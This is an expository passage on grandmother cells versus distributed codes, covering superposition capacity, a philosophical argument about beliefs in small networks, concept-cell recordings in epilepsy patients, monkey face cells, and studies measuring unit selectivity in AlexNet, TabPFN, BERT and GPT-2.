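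More recent mathematics also shows that simultaneous activity uses up capacity far more than a large repertoire does. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyses networks that store a whole set or sequence of symbols as one summed vector. Such networks can hold about half a bit per neuron, so 1,000 neurons could hold a list of about fifty symbols from a vocabulary of a thousand. Shi and colleagues report a related result for features. If a single fixed linear readout has to work for every combination of k active features, the number of units has to grow almost as fast as the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the number of features in the repertoire.

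It would be too quick to infer that a network needs local codes whenever it handles several items together. Four units can also represent the four items like this:

| | Code |
|---|---|
| cats | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| dogs | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| foxes | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| onions | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Every unit takes part in every item, so this code is as distributed as possible. But the four patterns are perpendicular, so any sum of them can be separated exactly into its component patterns. Cats and onions give 2, 0, 0, 2, while dogs and foxes give 2, 0, 0, −2. Patterns that don't overlap prevent the catastrophe, and a network can have such patterns without dedicating a unit to each item. The network does lose the extra capacity, because four units have room for only four perpendicular patterns.

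The argument for superposition and the argument from the catastrophe therefore lead to the same conclusion. Items that rarely occur together can share units with little harm, while items that often occur together usually need directions that don't overlap. A and B in the pentagon are an exception, because their overlap does no harm when both are present. The catastrophe by itself favours perpendicular directions, and it favours single units only when combined with something like a privileged basis. If that is right, networks that must hold several items at once should develop more local units than networks that handle one at a time. Researchers have tested this prediction in simulations.

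Trained networks seem to add patterns in roughly the way these arguments assume. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activity for the combined picture was close to the sum of the activities for the other two. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat, and ten further examples supported the result statistically. Adding the raw pixels did not work. They also describe "pink" as a direction that is the same for balls and for elephants. If all this held exactly, an elephant with a pink ball would produce the same activity as a pink elephant with a ball. The match is only approximate, so the difference may contain the information about which object is pink.

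### Sixteen propositions in one network

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a much stronger conclusion from distributed storage in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way.

Their argument starts from how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and people assume there is a fact about which one did. On this ordinary view, beliefs are separate states with meanings, which a person can gain or lose one at a time, and each can be active or idle on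 a given occasion.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. No unit or weight in the trained network stores "dogs have fur", since every judgement uses many weights, each of which affects many judgements. They also trained a second network in the same way on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be picked out as the added belief.

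The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when trained on identical examples. Many of the differences may therefore have nothing to do with fish eggs. The observation about the single network does not have this problem.

Critics replied that the beliefs might be discrete in a less obvious form. One suggestion was that each belief is a pattern of values across the four hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own set. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern lasts only as long as its input, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Another suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues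 accepted that dispositions last, but argued that one cannot be active while another is idle, because the same weights underlie all of them.

One test of the suggestion about dispositions is whether someone could remove one of them and leave the rest, as with Henry and his keys. The network has 73 weights and biases and only 16 judgements to get right, so there may well be some combination of small changes that reverses one judgement and hardly affects the other fifteen. These changes would be spread over the whole network, but the critics' own comparison was with a word processor, where the parts of a sentence are also spread across memory. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code of this sort would seriously undermine their argument, but said the critics had to show that one was likely.

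Clouseau's case is harder for the critics. The network correctly judged that cats have legs, which was not among its training examples, and there seems to be no fact about which stored propositions it inferred this from. But the network takes in a proposition and outputs a verdict with no intermediate steps. A larger network that reaches a conclusion through several layers could have activity for one premise and none for the other, which an experimenter could look for. The small network shows that storage without separable beliefs is possible, but not how common it is.

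The argument that a network has no beliefs because it has no separate units for them is also doubtful. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares it to physics, where quantum theory does not vindicate the everyday idea of a table, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables.

### Three claims about a concept and its units

Arguments about distributed codes often run together three claims about a concept C:

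- No unit responds only to C.
- No unit is needed for C.
- C has no location in the network at all.

Two of the codes already described show that whether a unit responds to only one feature is independent of whether it is needed. In the pentagon, no unit responds to only one feature, yet the second unit is needed because B and E both give the first unit a value of 0.31, and C and D both give it −0.81. In a brain with several copies of each grandmother cell, each copy responds only to the grandmother, but no single copy is needed. Feldman considered three or five copies per concept as protection against the death of cells, of which people lose about 100,000 a day.

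| | No unit responds only to C | No unit is needed for C | C has no location |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in the pentagon | true | false | false |
| Grandmother with five copies | false | true | false |

When features outnumber units and rarely occur together, theory gives good reasons to expect that no unit responds only to C. Sometimes it does so even when those conditions don't hold. Whether any single unit is needed for C depends on how much redundancy training has produced. The capacity argument doesn't determine that, so finding out requires removing units and observing the effect.

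The claim that C has no location gets almost no support. Each feature in the pentagon has an exact location, which is its direction. If a network's output depends on whether C is present, the activity between input and output must differ between the two cases, though the difference may be hard to find. For the two features that share one unit, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout recovers only half of the variation in each, however rare the features are. They also calculate that a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare. A researcher who tried only linear readouts would wrongly conclude that much of the information was missing. Some concepts may also occupy several dimensions or a curve instead of a single direction.

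Finding a location is still less than Clouseau's case requires, because only an intervention can show whether the network uses what is there.

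## Recordings from single cells in the brain

If features outnumber cells and rarely occur together, few cells should respond to only one concept. Recordings from human patients seemed to contradict this. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described cells that responded to one famous person across very different photographs, and in a few cases also to the person's written name.

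### Cells that respond to one person

The eight patients had epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, choosing the positions for medical reasons alone. Fine wires at the tips picked up the activity of cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers worked out which pictures had made a cell fire, and soon afterwards showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face.

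The wires picked up 993 signals in these later sessions, of which 343 came from single cells and 650 mixed the activity of several neighbouring cells. Only 132 signals rose well above their resting level for any picture. On average, these signals responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded to different views of the same thing, which was a person in 38 cases and a landmark, an animal or a food in the rest.

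One cell fired about five times shortly after each of seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston appeared. It was almost silent for most of the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to pictures of someone else dressed as Catwoman. The researchers showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 signals responded to pictures of a person or object and to the matching name, but to no other name.

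Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different people or things. A session lasted about half an hour, long enough to test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. If each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to find it in that time.

### The sampling argument

To calculate how much luck is involved, suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and the researchers show pictures of 100 of them, picked at random. The table gives the chance of each result for three kinds of cell.

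| Things the cell responds to | No response | Response to one picture | Response to two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 54 | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 500 | 1% | 3% | 96% |

The test easily identifies a cell that responds to 500 things, but it is bad at distinguishing a cell that responds to 54 things from one that responds to only one. If a 54-item cell responds at all, then about three times in four it responds to exactly one picture and looks like a grandmother cell. A grandmother cell would almost always respond to none of the 100 pictures. A response to exactly one picture is therefore 32 times as likely from a 54-item cell as from a grandmother cell, so a cell that responds this way is probably a grandmother cell only if grandmother cells are more than 32 times as common as 54-item cells.

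Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, reasoned in the opposite direction, using the responses of 1,425 signals in 34 sessions to estimate what share of all things a typical cell responds to. Their best estimate was 0.54 per cent, the source of the 54 in the table. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells, so about five million would respond to any one object.

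These numbers are rough. With a less strict definition of a response, the estimate rises to 1.2 per cent. The model also assumes that all cells are equally selective, and it predicts about 16 responsive cells in a typical session. The average was about 8, although the number of pictures that caused a response was close to the prediction. The responses were concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts, so some cells are probably less selective than others. Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound, partly because the wires miss cells that never fire and partly because the pictures showed things the patients knew well.

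The more serious uncertainty is which things to count. Waydo and colleagues allow that these cells might represent what a patient has encountered recently rather than everything the patient knows. There might be only a few hundred such things, and if there were 300, a cell that responded to 0.54 per cent of them would respond to fewer than two. It would be close to a grandmother cell until the set of recent things changed, although millions of other cells would still respond to the same thing.

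Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried stated their conclusion in the title of their 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. A sparse code uses a small fraction of the cells for each thing, which is the compromise Feldman had recommended for the brain. But 0.54 per cent is 5,400 cells in a million, far more than his 20 units in a million.

### Face cells that measure an axis

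Cells can also look selective for a person because of some feature of the person's face. Le Chang and Doris Tsao studied this possibility in monkeys in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They recorded from face cells, which respond more to faces than to other things and lie in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They described each face by a list of numbers, f. Some of the numbers give the positions of the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and others describe the texture of the face independently of its shape. Each face is then a point in a "face space". *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) gives the rule that Chang and Tsao found for a cell's response r:

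r = c·f + c₀

Here c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. The cell measures how far along its axis a face lies.

In a face space with only two dimensions and c₀ set to zero, a cell with the axis (1, 0) has a response of 2 to the face (2, 1). A cell with the axis (0.6, 0.8) also has a response of 2, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. It responds equally to every face on the line through (2, 1) and (0, 2.5). But only the face (2, 1) produces a response of 2 in both cells, so the pair of responses identifies it. Two cells are enough for two dimensions if their responses contain no noise. In Chang and Tsao's larger space, about 200 cells were enough to place any face.

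No cell in this scheme stands for a person. *Simple and complex cells revisited* (2023) points out that a face can change in any direction at right angles to a cell's axis without affecting the response. But in a small test, an axis cell could look like a grandmother cell. Plaut and McClelland discuss a 1992 experiment by Young and Yamane in which one monkey cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. An axis cell with a high threshold would do the same if those two faces lay furthest along its axis. Distinguishing the two kinds of cell requires varying the preferred face systematically, and showing more unrelated faces is a poor substitute.

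Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title as Chang and Tsao's paper, reject the claim that the code for faces has been "cracked". They argue that researchers had long proposed that groups of cells code faces jointly, and that the alternative of one cell per face is a straw man. The first point is fair, but the second goes too far, since some researchers do defend grandmother cells.

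Later work has complicated the account of the axis code. Until 2024 researchers had tested it only with unfamiliar faces, not with familiar ones such as a grandmother's. A cell's axis can also change within a single response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that face cells in macaques at first use the same axis for faces as for other objects, which helps to detect whether a face is present. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, they switch to an axis specific to faces. Averaging over the whole response would mix the two axes.

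The human cells might work in a similar way. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) draws on 3,173 cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus and proposes that each responds to a region in a space of visual features. A cell might then respond to several things because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject such visual explanations. They criticise one study of these "feature neurons" for showing each picture only once and for counting weak responses. They also note that the responses came too late for visual perception, at 438 milliseconds for cells that responded to one person.

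Their own term is "concept cells", and they think the patient's experience links the things a cell responds to. One of their example cells responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three men appeared in *Rocky* films. The responses to written names are the best evidence against a purely visual explanation. But in the 2005 study only eight of the 132 signals responded to a name as well as a picture, so a purely visual explanation could still be right for many of the others.

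### Responses in different contexts

A symbol has to keep its identity wherever it appears. So if the activity of a concept cell for Jackie Chan serves as a symbol, or part of one, the cell should respond to him in the same way whatever he is doing.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this by having nine patients memorise two short stories about each of two people, or in some sessions two places. At least one of the two people or places was known to make a cell fire. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. Of 737 signals, 33 differed between the two people or places. Only one of the 33 also differed between the two stories about the same person.

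This could be because the patients saw the same photograph in both stories, so the recordings made while they retold the stories aloud without seeing it are more informative. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 signals during the retelling. Sixteen of these still differed between the people, and none differed between the stories. Rey and colleagues also trained a statistical decoder on all the signals recorded while the patients were learning. It picked the right person in 84 per cent of trials but the right story in 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In rodents and monkeys, by contrast, cells in the hippocampus commonly change their responses with the context.

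Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, used a larger sample of 3,109 cells from 16 patients. In each trial the patient read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then saw two pictures one after the other and chose the one that fitted the question better. Of the 597 cells that distinguished the pictures, 524 showed no overall effect of the question and 73 did. One of those 73 responded only to a picture of a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was which item the patient had last seen in real life.

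That makes 12 per cent of cells sensitive to context, compared with one in 33 in the study by Rey and colleagues. The two results may be compatible. A question changes what the patient has to do with a picture, whereas a story about Jackie Chan does not. Bausch and colleagues could also detect smaller effects more easily, because they showed each picture about 30 times with each question, while Rey and colleagues' patients went through each story 10 to 15 times. Most of these cells keep their preference when the context changes, and some that are sensitive to context change only how strongly they respond.

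Another 127 cells distinguished the questions but not the pictures. Only 50 of the 3,109 cells responded to particular combinations, such as a train after the question "Brighter?". These resemble the John-subject units that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the brain usually links a picture to a question by activating separate cells together. In 40 pairs of cells, the picture cell tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before the question cell. This pattern was absent before the experiment and persisted after it.

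This is weak evidence about binding in general. The 40 pairs came from only six sessions with four patients. Each trial also had only one question, so the patient never had to keep two pairings of picture and question apart, the situation in which simultaneous activity becomes ambiguous.

### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009) that recordings from single cells make local codes plausible and support distributed codes less than most researchers assume. His argument depends on distinguishing what a cell responds to from what it codes for. He used the example of the model of reading with one unit per word, in which the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue" because the two words share letters, but that unit still codes only for "blue". By the same reasoning, a grandmother cell could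 respond a little to other elderly women.

Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that this makes the theory very hard to test with recordings. If a local unit may respond to several things and the brain has several copies of each unit, local and distributed codes can produce much the same activity. They could make sense of "codes for" only as a claim about where knowledge is stored. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of a single unit, and the model loses the word if that unit is removed. But Bowers's evidence was all selective activity, which does not show where knowledge is stored.

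They also asked which entities are supposed to have their own cells. McClelland's grandmother, Mrs Ethyl Watts Shaffer, is an easy case. The piece of toast that Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009 is harder, because he had never seen it before and so could not have had a cell for it, yet he presumably recognised it as toast. A defender of local codes could propose one cell for toast in general. But there are many kinds of toast, and wherever the theorist stops dividing them, one cell will stand for pieces that differ in ways that sometimes matter. The remaining option is to have a separate cell for every piece of toast ever eaten and let these cells jointly recognise the next one. The knowledge of toast would then be spread over many cells, so the code would no longer be local.

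The toast example is a good argument against giving everything its own cell. It is a weaker one against a mixed system that has dedicated cells for a few hundred important people and distributed codes for things like breakfast. Plaut and McClelland themselves call the grandmother one of the least problematic cases.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together, but they did not accept grandmother cells either. Bowers answered both comments the same year in *More on Grandmother Cells and the Biological Implausibility of PDP Models of Cognition*. As its title indicates, he responded to the charge of implausibility by making the same charge against distributed models of the kind that Plaut and McClelland build.

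Part of this dispute is about data. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things to which a cell responds might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that Waydo and colleagues had estimated the share of distinct things that each cell responds to. If each cell responded to only one thing, a share of 0.2 per cent would mean that the patient knew just 500 things, which is far too few. Recordings with more pictures, and with careful variations of the preferred ones, could improve the estimate and help to decide whether the responses reflect visual features or personal associations.

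More recordings would not settle the question of definition. Both sides could agree on every response of the Mr. T cell and still disagree about whether it codes for Mr. T and responds to Dolph Lundgren as a side effect, or is part of the patterns of activity that represent both men. The changing definition may explain why the same researchers are cited on different sides. Horace Barlow criticised grandmother cells in 1972, but Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes him as claiming that they exist and that researchers can now study them reliably. *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) further objects to Bowers that the mere possibility of grandmother cells is too weak a reason to accept them. That seems right, though the objection applies equally to anyone who infers a distributed code merely because the recordings permit one.

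### Whether the patient needs the cell

A recording gives a correlation between a cell's activity and whatever the researchers happened to show the patient. The Halle Berry cell may help the patient recognise Halle Berry, or it may fire because recognition has already happened elsewhere in the brain. It responded mainly between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider late for visual perception.

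Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. To treat a patient's epilepsy, surgeons removed the medial temporal lobe from both sides of his brain. The patient, known as H.M., could no longer form new memories, but apart from subtle deficits he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. So people can apparently recognise familiar things without most of the region where researchers found concept cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga therefore describe these cells as building blocks for memories of events. Researchers could not have inferred this role from the cells' responses alone, which look just like those of a cell for recognising people.

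An operation on that scale removes too many cells to show what any one of them does. A more precise test would disrupt the interaction between picture cells and question cells and check whether the patient then fails to retrieve the right memory or makes the wrong choice. The University of Bonn (2026), where Bausch works, calls this an important next step.

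## Recordings from single units in trained networks

A researcher can read the exact activity of every unit in a trained network, on as many inputs as time allows. The neuroscientists who found the Jennifer Aniston cell could not know what else would have made it fire. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) avoided this uncertainty by training small networks on an artificial task and testing every hidden unit on every pattern in that task.

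There is no complete list of photographs or sentences, so for most networks researchers still have to choose which inputs to test. They also have to decide what counts as a selective unit, and their measures give very different results.

### Measuring selectivity

The simplest method is to sort the inputs by how strongly they activate a unit and look at the top few. Precision is the share of these top inputs that belong to one class. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues used the top 60 images and called a unit an "object detector" if its precision was above 75 per cent.

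The class-conditional mean score uses all the inputs. If μ_A is the unit's average activity for class A and μ_B is its average for everything else, the score is

(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

This is 1 if the unit is never active outside the class, and 0 if the two averages are equal.

The strictest test, which Bowers and his colleagues use for local codes, requires a unit's lowest activity for any member of the class to be higher than its highest activity for any other input. The difference between these two values is the gap.

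Suppose a researcher tests three units on 100 photographs, ten of which show cats.

| | Activity for the 10 cats | Activity for the 90 others | Class-mean score | Precision (top five) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 for every cat | 10 for five, 0 for the rest | 0.80 | 0% | −5 |
| Unit 2 | 10 for every cat | 9 for all | 0.05 | 100% | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 10 for five, 0 for five | 0 for all | 1 | 100% | 0 |

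Unit 1 has a high class-mean score because most photographs without cats don't activate it. But its five strongest photographs contain no cats, so someone who looked only at those wouldn't connect it with cats. Unit 2 separates cats from everything else perfectly, and a later unit with a threshold of 9.5 could use its output to detect them, yet its class-mean score is close to zero. Unit 3 has perfect scores on both common measures but misses half the cats.

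Of the three tests, only the no-overlap test picks out Unit 2 alone, but one mislabelled photograph in a million is enough to make a unit fail it. A less strict measure, informedness, is the share of the class that activates the unit above a threshold minus the share of all other inputs that do. The researcher chooses the threshold that makes this difference largest.

### "Object detectors" in image networks

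In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

No unit passed the no-overlap test, although many looked selective by the looser measures. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a class-mean score above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest class-mean score, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11, so it resembles Unit 1. Another unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the images that activated it most strongly were most often of orangutans.

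Their main example is a unit that seems to detect Monarch butterflies. Its class-mean score is 0.92, and 59 of its 60 strongest images are Monarchs, so it is an object detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues. But the photographs included 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 contain only 5 per cent of them. Seventy-two Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold where informedness is highest (0.82), the unit detects most of the Monarchs, but around 99 per cent of the images above the threshold show something else.

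That figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. Suppose that 94 per cent of Monarchs and 12 per cent of other images lie above the threshold, which gives an informedness of 0.82. About 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other images then pass, and an image that passes is nearly eight times as likely to show a Monarch as one picked at random. The unit can't identify a Monarch by itself, but it carries information about Monarchs that a later layer could combine with the activity of other units.

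Gale and colleagues also tried activation maximisation, in which a program generates images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. They asked volunteers whether the images for each unit shared a recognisable object, animal or place. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for 59 per cent of the output units, but for fewer than 5 per cent of the units in the two hidden layers tested. When volunteers agreed on the object in a hidden unit's images, it usually did not match the category of the photograph that activated the unit most.

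Newer image networks did no better. Researchers had labelled certain units as bus detectors because the areas of an image where the units were active overlapped with the areas that showed a bus. For the unit with the greatest overlap in one of these networks, none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly was of a bus.

These results are a good reason not to call such units object detectors. They are weaker evidence that the units have no clear meaning, because the test used only the categories used to train or test the networks. The Monarch unit might respond perfectly to an orange and black pattern that is common on Monarchs but has no category of its own. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other categories.

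### When local codes appear

In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), Bowers argued that networks often learn local codes. Three years later, he was part of the team that found none in AlexNet. Both claims can be right if local codes appear only under certain conditions. His review describes an early example from 1995, when Berkeley and colleagues found local codes in small networks with Gaussian units, whose activity peaks at one level of input and falls off on either side, but not in networks with the more common sigmoid units, whose activity only rises as input increases.

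The superposition catastrophe suggests that a network also learns local units when it has to keep several items active at once. Bowers and three colleagues tested this in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activity back into itself, to hold several words at once over the same units. It learned local units for letters and words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

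Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) varied the conditions separately in a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*. Each word had three "letters": an opening consonant, a vowel (sometimes a pair such as "ea") and a closing consonant. Each position had ten options, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had 200 hidden units and learned to repeat either single words or lists of up to nine, drawn from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. The researchers then showed it all 1,000 words one at a time and recorded from every hidden unit. They counted a unit as letter-selective if the gap in its activity between words with a given letter and words without it was more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

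| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letter-selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | None |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | None |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | None |
| Lists | 300 | Almost as good as for familiar words | 33 |

One of the 33 units was active for every word that contained a K and for no others. When the researchers repeated the simulation five times, they found 24 such units on average, and again none in the other three conditions.

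Training on lists also took far longer, so long training or a hard task might have produced the local units. To check this, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by reducing the number of hidden units. With only ten, the network needed 10 million rounds of training and still had no unit with a gap above 0.5. They also predicted that earlier models of memory for lists would have local units if they could recall new items and none if they could not. The prediction held in all three of the models they rebuilt.

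The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary is the most informative case because it also had to hold several words at once, yet it kept a distributed code. Bowers and colleagues think it learned to resolve ambiguous blends by guessing the most likely familiar words, which would explain why it failed on new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each blend for guessing to work. So the need to hold several items together favours local codes only when the network has no easier way to resolve the ambiguity.

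Even the network with the K unit mixes local and distributed codes. A typical word strongly activated about 14 per cent of its hidden units, or 28, but a word with three letters should activate only about three of the letter units. Bowers and colleagues cite this density against researchers who infer from the number of active cells in the brain that grandmother cells are unlikely. They are right that a network can have local units when many units are active, but most of the activity in this network came from units that did not stand for any single letter.

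Local codes can also emerge in networks that don't have to hold several items at once. In the 2018 study, Gale and colleagues trained networks without recurrent connections to sort patterns into ten classes, one pattern at a time. Each pattern was a row of 500 ones and zeros. Patterns in the same class shared a block of ones, and the rest of the row was random. Usually up to 10 per cent of the hidden units were local, meaning their activity for one class did not overlap with their activity for the others.

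These local units seem to depend on a shortcut in the data. When the researchers damaged the shared block by randomly turning some of its ones into zeros, the number of local units fell, reaching zero at about 40 per cent damage. Networks whose output was a pattern over 50 units also learned many more local hidden units than networks with one output unit per class. A network with a local code at the output may not need another one just before it.

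Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off some hidden units at each step, hardly changed the number of local units at the usual levels of 20 to 50 per cent. When 90 per cent of the units were off, the average rose to 74, from 18 without dropout. Gale and colleagues suggest that this happens because a distributed pattern loses some of its units at every step, whereas a local unit is either intact or missing, and copies can protect against its loss. With only ten classes, 74 local units must include many copies.

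AlexNet handles one image at a time and has one output unit per category. Based on the simulations, both are reasons to expect few local units in its last hidden layer, but they don't fully explain the result. The 2018 study suggested that local codes might appear in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, but Gale and colleagues found none in the two layers before the last one either. AlexNet is also far larger than the simulated networks, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the difference in results.

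### A search in a model for tables

In their paper *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for such cells in TabPFN, a newer kind of network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and had it predict four outcomes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. They then checked whether any of its 2,304 units tracked particular diagnoses.

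Their measures start from mutual information, which is how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about whether a patient has a given diagnosis. For each diagnosis, they rank all the units by mutual information. A unit's surprisal is −log p, where p is the share of units that carry at least as much information as it does. The top unit has p = 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74. Selectivity is the unit's surprisal for one diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses, so a unit that ranks high for one diagnosis and at the bottom for all the others would score close to 1.

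The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, for a unit in the last layer that tracked congenital malformations when the model was predicting intensive care. The unit's surprisal of 6.13 means that it ranked about fifth for that diagnosis. For predicting hospitalisation, the best unit tracked transport accidents, with a selectivity of 0.62. Both selectivities were statistically significant, but those of the best units for the other two outcomes were not. They conclude that some units are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell.

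This measure uses only ranks, so some unit comes first for every diagnosis, even if all the units carry almost no information about it. A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), uses the amount of mutual information directly. It also tests significance by shuffling the diagnoses among the patients many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a score as high. Fewer than 1 per cent of the units passed this test.

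The best-scoring units in the follow-up tracked conditions such as depressive episodes, obesity and heart failure, rather than congenital malformations or transport accidents as before. The researchers had changed the model version, the measure and the test, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Still, it would be unwise to base an explanation of TabPFN on any one of these units.

### Describing units in words

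All these studies start from a list of categories and look for units that match. There is no obvious list for language models, so researchers often start with a unit, look at the inputs that activate it most, and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that such descriptions can depend on the choice of texts. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number in its final layer as a neuron. The questions from the website Quora with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The highest-valued sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels described someone pulling an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

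To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top sentences for some direction or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both judges found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

People found these patterns far more often than they found patterns in random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, and random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as individual neurons.

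Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so they form clusters, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to come from the same cluster and share some feature, even if the direction doesn't track that feature. In another collection, a different cluster may lie furthest in the same direction. The judges' imagination also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

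These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream of BERT, a transformer. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the result for random directions is not very surprising. The hidden units of an MLP layer are a fairer test. Some directions were consistent across all four collections. For about 2 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. That is much more than chance would produce, but detecting it requires the full range of activity, and the top ten sentences may not reveal it.

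In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description of MLP units in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes their procedure. They ran 60,000 short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each unit's activity at every token. For each unit, they gave the five excerpts with the highest activity to GPT-4, a much stronger model, which wrote a short description such as "days of the week". To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the unit's activity on ten excerpts, five from among those with the highest activity and five chosen at random, and correlated the predictions with the real activity. They published descriptions of about 300,000 units, of which about 1,700 scored at least 0.8.

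Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions, taking each one literally as a claim that the unit is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. Units were active on 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the text that activated them fitted. The unit for "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were no more accurate.

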